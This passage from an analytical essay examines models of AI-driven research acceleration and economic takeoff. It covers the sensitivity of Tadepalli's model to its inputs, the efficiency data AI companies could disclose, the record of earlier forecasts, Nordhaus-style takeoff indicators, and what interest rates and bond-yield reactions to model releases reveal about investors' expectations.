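efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.47

The published figure for capability returns, 3.45, differs because of rounding. Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times. The 95% interval was 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. Both conditions held in 49% of draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws, so efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck.

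The 49% is the share of draws from distributions chosen to span the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. A different choice of distributions would give a different share. The data are also noisy and describe past AI development. Some of them cover different periods, since the staff figures start in late 2022 and the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025. A probability would also have to allow for errors in the model, which represents AI with better research taste than any person only as a gain in efficiency.

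Learning how fast efficiency grows would remove 45% of the variance, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. Removing the remaining 31% would require learning efficiency growth and at least one other input. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

An input with a low index can still affect whether the capability condition holds. Lowering k to 0.52 reduces baseline capability returns from 3.45 to 1.37, and lowering σ to zero reduces them to 1.35. The condition still holds after either change alone, but making both changes reduces returns to 0.53, and the condition fails.

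### How the ranking depends on the ranges

The range for efficiency growth combines four estimates. The estimate closest to the quantity the model uses, a growth rate of 1.17 based on the falling price of running open models, gets half the weight. Two estimates of training-efficiency growth, 0.99 for language models and 0.92 for computer vision, get a sixth each. The last sixth goes to a rate of 0.09, which counts only language-model improvements that work equally well at every scale.

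That last estimate is far below the final range. Tadepalli averages the four sources' own margins of error, which leaves out how much the sources disagree. Including that disagreement would raise the standard deviation from 0.40 to about 1.0 in log units.

Other estimates of training efficiency vary just as widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds growth of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. If the same rates applied to running models, efficiency returns would be about 0.5 for the first estimate and between 3 and 5 for the second.

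A simplified calculation shows how the ranking changes with the assumed uncertainty. It uses only the efficiency condition, sets the best guess exactly at the threshold and assumes normally distributed errors. The standard deviation for the growth of research effort is fixed at 0.17, which matches Tadepalli's range.

| Standard deviation for efficiency growth | Variance removed by learning efficiency growth | Variance removed by learning research effort growth |
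|---|---|---|
| 1.0, including disagreement between sources | 85% | 2% |
| 0.40, as in Tadepalli's model | 64% | 10% |
| 0.17 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.10 | 17% | 53% |

Modellers should therefore recalculate the ranking after each new measurement. Once someone has measured efficiency growth to within about 10%, the growth of research effort becomes the better target. The indices give the share of variance that a perfect measurement would remove. A new study of efficiency with an error as large as the present uncertainty of 0.40 would remove 28% of the variance rather than 64%.

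### What happens when experiments need chips

A quantity that the model leaves out can't appear in the ranking, however important it is. Tadepalli includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute for their experiments, and acknowledges that experiments could be one of the biggest bottlenecks.

The upper end of the range for research effort allows for past growth in experiments. Experiments, which grow at a rate of 1.3, get two thirds of the weight, and staff, which grows at 0.85, gets one third. Research effort then grows at 1.15, and efficiency returns fall to 0.80.

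That adjustment concerns only the past. During an acceleration on fixed chips, experiments would stop growing, and more AI labour would raise only the other third of research effort. If labour and experiments combine in a Cobb–Douglas function, the result is

efficiency returns = (0.92 / 3) / 1.15 = 0.27

Capability returns fall to 0.86, so both conditions fail. Efficiency would have to grow about 31-fold a year to meet its condition, but the top of Tadepalli's range is only 7.5-fold. Measuring efficiency growth more precisely within that range would therefore not change the result.

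Better algorithms might also make experiments cheaper. If the cost of experiments fell as fast as the cost of AI labour, efficiency returns would be back at 0.80, close enough to the threshold for efficiency growth to matter again. A modeller who accounts for experiments should therefore first find out whether researchers can learn as much from smaller experiments as from large ones.

### What companies could publish

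Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could measure and share without giving away too much. The three main gaps they identify are how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, how they divide research spending among inputs, and how much AI contributes to research.

Their 15% test lets us roughly compare the growth of efficiency with the gain in research effort per index point, though they don't calculate Sobol indices. We can use Ho's 80% interval for efficiency growth, 2- to 50-fold a year, and treat the earlier estimates of the gain per point, about 3% to 21%, as a 90% interval. If these are the only uncertain inputs, efficiency growth accounts for 57% of the variance in the logarithm of the feedback loop's strength, and the gain per point accounts for 43%. Direct evidence of AI's contribution is therefore almost as valuable in this model as better efficiency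 data.

| Data | What they would reveal | Available in early December 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of each model since 2024, including reinforcement learning | Growth of training efficiency | An upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models | Rivals could learn from it |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI | Growth of research effort and its elasticities | Scattered shares and growth rates | Secrecy, and no suitable price index |
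| Staff by role and seniority | Growth of research labour | Mostly total headcounts | Headcounts mix researchers with other staff |
| Research gain from a more capable model | Strength of the feedback loop | Staff polls, an automation index and agents' success rates | Self-reports, and no common method |
| Progress with more staff, more compute or both | λ, and whether labour can replace compute | Answers from OpenAI staff to a related question | Trials are expensive and surveys hypothetical |

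Cunningham and colleagues and Tadepalli want different kinds of efficiency data. Cunningham and colleagues want data on training compute, which would show how much less compute a company needs to produce a given capability. Tadepalli's takeoff model requires data on how much less compute a finished AI model uses to do a given task. A company could measure this by running its old and new models on the same tasks and reporting the compute used per success.

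Training compute would still be very useful. Ho's statistical method assumes that all companies have equally good software at any given date. Epoch AI reports an objection from the researcher Parker Whitfill that growth could be as much as nine times slower without this assumption. Training compute figures for a series of models from a single company would avoid the problem. The figures would also need to include compute for reinforcement learning, for which there is too little public data to establish a trend.

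OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed more about pretraining loss. OpenAI released figures for 13 models, as Cotra and Denain describe, and Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in December. But estimating algorithmic efficiency from loss also requires knowing how much training compute was used. Suppose a fall in loss corresponds to 20 times as much effective compute. If the company used four times as many chips, its algorithms became five times as efficient, but if it used 20 times as many, they didn't improve at all. This distinction matters for interpreting OpenAI's recent acceleration, which gw attributes partly to larger training runs.

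AI companies may start publishing loss figures regularly. OpenAI's chief scientist wants companies to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they had better ways to monitor AI, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Comparing companies' figures would require a shared test, since thezvi points out that different tokenizers and datasets produce different scores.

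The share of research spending that goes to running AI is still unknown, because OpenAI's 100-fold figure describes growth from an unstated level. Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, according to Mint. If each cost $1 an hour to run, they would cost about $260 million a year, and at $10 an hour about $2.6 billion. A modeller who knew the hourly cost and the total research budget could calculate the share.

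Anthropic also proposes that companies regularly publish how much compute they devote to AI research, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's first figures cover one week in July, when safety work received about 6% of its research compute. They don't show how compute was divided between experiments and AI labour, which the takeoff models need.

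Even complete budgets would not show whether a company that tripled its spending bought three times as much or paid higher prices. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies to publish a price index for their research inputs too, because chips are getting cheaper while salaries are not.

The ideal evidence of AI's contribution to research would be a randomized trial that measured how much research improves when staff get a more capable model. The trial could compare two AI models instead of AI with no AI. Developers would then have less reason to withhold tasks they didn't want to do without AI, as some did in METR's second trial.

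The two models should be several index points apart. The standard error for the new developers in METR's second trial was about 6%. With models one point apart, distinguishing a 9% gain from a 15% gain would take five to six times as many tasks. With models five points apart, the same rates compound to gains of 54% and 101%, which METR's precision would have been enough to distinguish. A modeller would still have to convert the result into research effort.

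Anthropic has a more direct source for the automated share than time horizons. Tadepalli notes that the company's automation index covers 378 categories of work, weighted by staff time, but that Anthropic published only the totals. The full list would let outsiders check how much work AI does in each category. The list would barely narrow the forecast in Tadepalli's model, because the capability condition usually holds anyway, but it would be far more useful for Kwa's forecast of the automated share.

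**Bottlenecks.** Cunningham and colleagues would ideally give research teams random amounts of labour and compute. It would be much cheaper to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Suppose they answer 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5 times. The last answer implies that λ is log₂(1.5), or 0.58, which can't be inferred from steady growth alone. Under a Cobb–Douglas function, doubling both would speed up progress by 1.1 × 1.2, or 1.32 times, so the managers' higher answer suggests that labour and compute are complements. Their answers would be guesses, but they would be direct evidence about bottlenecks, which Tadepalli's model leaves out.

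### Secrecy and what outsiders can do

Some of the most useful data show how a company makes progress. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company said its redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but fears the details would give rivals a "roadmap". OpenAI had similar doubts about publishing its loss figures but did so because it considered shared safety measures more urgent.

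As a compromise, an independent evaluator could see the training compute of every model and publish only the growth rate of efficiency, with a margin of error. A modeller could use that figure in a likelihood, and rivals would learn little about how the company achieved it. The margin might be wide, since much of the evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations. Companies would also have to agree to take part. CSET notes that evidence about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases, and recommends carefully designed transparency rules.

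Outsiders can make at least one important measurement without a company's permission. They could test whether the gap between old and new designs keeps widening at larger scales. The 2025 experiments on whether algorithmic gains depend on scale used at most about 10^18 FLOP per run, and their lead researcher had little compute available. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed does about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. At $2 an hour, a run of 10^21 FLOP, a thousand times larger, would cost around $1,400. The older designs use modern chips less efficiently, and a proper comparison needs many runs, so the whole study might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The results could help explain why efficiency estimates for the same period of AI research can be as far apart as 0.09 and 0.99.

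## Testing the model against growth, productivity and interest rates

A close fit to old records is weak evidence for a model, because the modeller chose the parameters to produce that fit. New data can separate explanations that fit the old records equally well. For the company whose revenue grew 7.4-fold in a year, better AI may have caused all of the growth, or better AI and wider adoption may each have contributed a factor of 2.7. If adoption then stops growing while AI keeps improving at the same pace, revenue should grow another 7.4-fold under the first explanation but only 2.7-fold under the second.

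Forecasters can sometimes run such a test without waiting, by fitting a model to early data and checking its predictions for later years. Kwa doubts that such a *backtest* would work for METR's simpler model, because AI had automated so little research before 2025. With Kwa's exponent set to 0.2, automating 5% of research tasks in 2024 would have made research only 1% faster. A model with no automation would predict those years almost as well, so a successful backtest would not support the automation curve.

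Kwa's model predicts that the automated share will be between 52% and 77% in January 2027 if it was 37.5% in January 2026 (the middle of Kwa's range) and effective compute grows 13-fold over the year. Uplift would rise from 1.6 to between 2.1 and 4.3. A good randomized trial could check that range, but a staff poll probably could not, because its bias may be as large as the predicted change.

Kwa also expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress "hits a wall" or people deliberately slow it. These exceptions make the claim harder to test, but Kwa does describe a wall as slower growth in compute and staff around 2030, no breakthroughs in AI design and nothing new worth spending money on. Anyone who claims in 2036 that progress hit a wall should have to show that these conditions held.

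### The record of earlier forecasts

In GATE's default run, world output grows by 23% in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3% a year. The prediction can't be checked yet, but Epoch AI itself considers it "extremely unlikely". The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, who host the podcast behind *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, put the chance at around one in a thousand. Benzell points out that growth this fast would have to reach the average worker everywhere, including people who mine ore by hand and people who clean houses.

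GATE's investment figures have already failed as predictions. Epoch AI matched GATE's starting point to actual compute spending, but the model's hypothetical planner raises AI investment immediately.

| | Investment in 2025 |
|---|---|
| GATE, default settings | $25 trillion, or 24% of world output |
| GATE, with the R&D wedge and investor uncertainty | About $16 trillion, or 15% of world output |
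| Five largest US technology firms, all capital spending | $380 billion |

The last figure comes from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), which also reports forecasts that these firms will spend roughly twice as much in 2026. The comparison is rough because it leaves out other companies and includes some spending by the five firms that has nothing to do with AI. But even if true AI investment was three times as high, GATE's default figure was still more than 20 times too large.

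The R&D wedge does not explain this shortfall in spending, although it could account for many others. When Epoch AI set the wedge to 10, modeled investment in 2025 barely changed. Adding investor uncertainty narrowed the gap substantially, but only to about 40-fold.

Epoch AI lists other possible reasons for the gap, such as fear of future regulation or taxes, the unknown cost of robots, and flaws in GATE that investors can see, but it can't tell which matters most. It also treats the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That position is coherent because a planner's best choice is not a forecast of what companies will do. However, a modeller who blames investors for every gap can't learn anything about GATE from spending data. Adding bottlenecks until the model matches the data creates a similar problem, because the match no longer tests the model. Epoch AI kept its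 add-ons optional partly because it worried about forcing the model to produce a desired result.

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model made the opposite mistake. According to the AI Futures Project, it predicted in 2023 that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would arrive in about 2040. Compute and algorithms improved faster than Davidson expected, and with updated inputs the model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson's default had software efficiency doubling every 2.5 years. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold annual growth, which produces in one year the gain that Davidson's default produces in four.

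This failure concerns only the speed of progress. The distance still to go is untested, because nobody has yet trained a system with anything like the 10^36 FLOP that Davidson's best guess requires for full automation. Updating the speed while keeping the distance fixed automatically produces an earlier date. But if efficiency gains as researchers now measure them are worth less than the gains Davidson had in mind, the distance should grow too, and the date should move less.

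The AI Futures Project thinks that forecasts based on compute have a surprisingly good record overall. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050, which Cotra moved to 2040 two years later. Moravec's 2010 date, the only one to have passed, was wrong. The others look good mainly because they compare well with what most people believed at the time and because current models give similar dates. Intermediate predictions, such as next year's investment or efficiency growth, are a better test because they can be proved wrong sooner.

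### Nordhaus's tests and the Takeoff Tracker

Economists have also tried to describe what a takeoff would look like in national statistics. In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus asked whether the world was approaching an *economic singularity*, a point after which advances in computing and AI make growth accelerate rapidly. Nordhaus proposed six signs:

- capital, such as machines and software, easily replaces labour
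- productivity growth rises
- capital receives a growing share of income
- the capital stock grows faster than output
- information technology makes up a growing share of capital
- more productivity growth escapes the official accounts

Before ChatGPT was released, Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Stanford researchers have since built the Takeoff Tracker, a regularly updated version of his tests. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* explains why they kept only three of the six signs. They dropped the ease of replacing labour and unrecorded productivity growth because both are hard to measure, and the ratio of capital to output because they could not tell which way it should move. Companies may build up AI equipment before it produces much, which raises the ratio, but highly automated capital should eventually produce more per unit, which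 lowers it.

The tracker adds other series to make 12 indicators. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) gives these verdicts for the United States as of May 2026:

| Evidence of takeoff | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Computing and similar equipment as a share of all equipment; software's share of software and research assets; growth of electricity generation |
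| None | Growth of output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; the 10-year real interest rate; capital's share of the electronics supply chain; the highest such share in any industry |

*Total factor productivity* is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not account for. The supply-chain indicators measure what share of a dollar spent on a product ends up paying for capital instead of labour, counting every supplier along the chain. If machines could build more machines without human help, that share would be 100%.

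The researchers see no decisive evidence of takeoff, and the five positive verdicts are weaker than they look. For each indicator, the tracker simulates how far ordinary fluctuations could have moved it from its 2010 trend level. A reading above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one above 95% as strong evidence. About a fifth of readings would pass the 80% threshold without any takeoff. If the indicators were independent, at least five of the 12 would pass it by chance about 7% of the time. But three of the five involve software or computing equipment, so they aren't independent and the real chance is probably higher.

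Both strong verdicts also come from series that were already rising before modern AI. The tracker compares each series with a flat line from 2010 onwards, so by design it counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. This is reasonable for tracking a slow shift from labour to capital, but it can't show that AI caused the shift.

The lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, was more optimistic about productivity. Fortune (2026) reports his estimate that US productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. Revised figures showed that employers had added 181,000 jobs that year, not 584,000, while output kept growing at a healthy pace. Brynjolfsson took this as a sign that earlier investment in AI was starting to raise productivity. A few months later, the tracker showed labour productivity still in line with recent levels.

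Faster GDP growth would not settle the question either. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the AI inside it never does useful work, so growth from construction is evidence of spending on AI, not of what AI can do.

### What ordinary growth rules out

How strongly ordinary growth counts against a takeoff depends on how quickly a model expects AI to spread. Suppose "ordinary" means that the economy grows by less than 5% in a year. The following probabilities are only illustrative:

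| What is happening | Probability before the data | Chance of ordinary growth | Probability after ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff with fast adoption | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Takeoff inside AI laboratories | 40% | 90% | 48% |
| No takeoff | 40% | 95% | 51% |

Ordinary growth is 19 times as probable without a takeoff as with a takeoff and fast adoption (0.95/0.05). This *likelihood ratio* nearly rules out the fast-adoption model. For a takeoff inside laboratories, the ratio is only 1.06 (0.95/0.90), because AI could be speeding up research at OpenAI and Anthropic enormously while hospitals, builders and shops work much as before. The probability of a laboratory takeoff rises, because it gains some of the probability that the fast-adoption model loses.

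GATE and Davidson's model belong near the first row, because neither has a delay between developing AI and using it. Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model don't calculate GDP, so a modeller can't test them against GDP growth without adding an observation model that includes a delay. The result then depends on the delay the modeller chooses. If allowing for a delay of several years raised the probability of ordinary growth under the fast-adoption model from 5% to 60%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 19 to 1.6.

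A second ordinary year would add less evidence than the first. If slow purchasing departments or a shortage of electricity kept AI's effects out of the 2026 figures, they would probably do the same in 2027. Multiplying 19 by 19 to get odds of 361 to 1 would therefore overstate the evidence, because it treats the two years as independent.

### Interest rates as a forecast

GDP figures record growth only after it has happened. Interest rates depend partly on what investors expect, so they might show a coming takeoff years earlier. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that investors who expected AI to cause either explosive growth or human extinction would push long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates far above their normal level.

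The argument starts with a standard equation called the Ramsey rule:

r = p + m × g

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption. The term p measures impatience and includes the risk of dying before a loan is repaid. The factor m measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With m at 1 and p at 1%, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%.

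People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save now and would rather borrow, which lets lenders charge higher interest rates. People who expect to die soon also have little reason to save, so a 10% yearly risk of extinction would add roughly 10 percentage points to p. Stock prices are harder to interpret because fast growth would raise both future profits and the interest rate investors use to discount them, while extinction would make shares worthless.

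In an earlier online essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that the 30-year real rate in the United States was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, and that Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond in 2021 at a real rate of −2.4%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were making an enormous mistake. Anyone who believed markets were mistaken could borrow cheaply or bet on rising rates.

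The 2023 paper tests whether growth expectations affect interest rates by combining bond yields with professional forecasts for up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised their growth expectations by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. At that slope, moving from 2% to 30% growth would raise rates by about 15 points, rather than the 28 in the simple calculation. No country in the data had expected growth anywhere near 30%, so this is a very long extrapolation. Growth expectations explained only 1% to 27% of the variation in rates.

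The evidence on catastrophe is more indirect. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life considerably, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings fit the idea that people invest less in the future when they are less likely to live to see it, but they don't show how a whole market would respond if everyone faced the same risk.

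### How much a normal rate rules out

A normal interest rate is strong evidence that investors are not confident of an imminent takeoff, but much weaker evidence that they consider it impossible. Suppose consumption normally grows by 2% a year, and AI may raise growth to 30% a year starting ten years from now. With m at 1 and p at 1%, the 30-year real rate would be:

| Probability of the takeoff | 30-year real rate |
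|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

The rate rises slowly at first because a bond keeps its full value in the scenarios without a takeoff. In the scenarios with one, the repayment is worth almost nothing to people who have become hundreds of times richer. A 10% chance of takeoff therefore lowers the bond's price by about 10%, which raises the annual rate on a 30-year bond by only a third of a percentage point. Central bank decisions or an ageing population can easily move rates by that much.

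In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. Halperin took this to mean that markets are not confidently forecasting 30% growth soon. Growth of 5% would be astonishing by recent standards, but Halperin thought it would be hard to detect in interest rates.

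Interest rates had risen by roughly three percentage points since the pandemic, probably because central banks were fighting inflation. Companies were also borrowing heavily to build data centres, which pushes rates up whether or not the investment succeeds. A modeller who attributed the whole rise to higher expected growth would mistake the effects of ordinary monetary policy for evidence of a takeoff.

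### Objections to the interest-rate argument

A takeoff could make the future more uncertain as well as richer, and people save more when they are uncertain, which lowers interest rates. With m at 1, the Ramsey rule subtracts half the variance of growth from the real rate. A standard deviation of 20 percentage points therefore lowers the real rate by 2 points, which would offset the effect of a modest rise in expected growth but not of a jump to 30%.

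Nicholas Decker raises a different problem in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). Growth brings better and entirely new products as well as more of the old ones. If a dollar could buy a cure for ageing in 2040, people might want to save more dollars for 2040, and interest rates would fall. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and rates, and that the same could happen if people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours'. They argue that a risk of extinction would still raise rates in both cases.

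The most serious objection is that AI might enrich only a few owners, in which case most people would still have reason to save. Chow and colleagues replied that wealthy investors have the most influence on interest rates, and that an economy growing by 30% a year would almost certainly benefit nearly everyone.

The economist Caleb Maresca has since built one model in which AI raises interest rates and another in which it lowers them. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that households with more wealth when AI arrives will control more of its labour. Households therefore compete to save, but one-year interest rates still rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without that competition, because savers demand a high return before they will lend their wealth. In the later model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could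 Lower Interest Rates* (2026), households are also unequal, but the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. The extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%.

Under this second observation model, today's unremarkable interest rates would be compatible with investors expecting a takeoff. A modeller unsure which model is right should give interest rates much less weight than the Ramsey rule alone would suggest.

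### How bonds react to new AI models

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI. To isolate the effect of AI news, Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If new models made investors expect faster growth, the Ramsey rule implies yields should have risen. They fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

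Other news could have caused the fall, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with thousands of sets of random dates. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, they found that a result as strong as theirs would occur by chance about 4% of the time with a window of 15 trading days on either side of the release, and 13% of the time with 30 days on either side.

Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier after 17 releases and later after 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases followed by earlier forecasts. In the shorter window, a result that strong would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The effect kept the same direction when they left out any one, two or three dates, although some omissions made it statistically insignificant.

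In a simple version of the Ramsey model with m set to 2, the average release either lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. These numbers are hard to believe when added up, because thirty releases would have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 points, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. The 30-year real rate actually rose from 1.6% to 2.75% between the end of 2022 and March 2026, so other forces must have more than cancelled any effect of the releases.

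Several explanations for falling yields don't require lower growth expectations. One is Maresca's account of unequal households. Kung and Paron offer another in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, arguing that falling yields need not be bad news for AI. As Andrews and Farboodi summarise this view, faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The evidence is mixed at best. The price of insurance against a US government default showed no strong pattern around the releases, and yields on high-quality corporate bonds fell too. Shares in Nvidia, whose chips many AI companies use, also showed no consistent reaction, which is odd if investors were learning something important about AI.

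The type of release also seems to matter. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that bond yields fell around releases of closed models but rose by about a tenth of a percentage point around releases of open models, which anyone can download. The pooled effect was hard to distinguish from zero. Investors may expect freely available AI to spread its benefits more widely, but the bond data can't confirm this.

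Corporate investment suggests more bullish expectations. Wachter and Wachter argue that the largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow in line with their spending, and they use a model to infer high expected GDP growth from that spending, with large uncertainty. However, the managers who build data centres may simply disagree about AI with the investors who buy 30-year government bonds. Fitting a takeoff model to capital spending would calibrate it to the managers' expectations, which could be wrong even if the model reproduced them perfectly.
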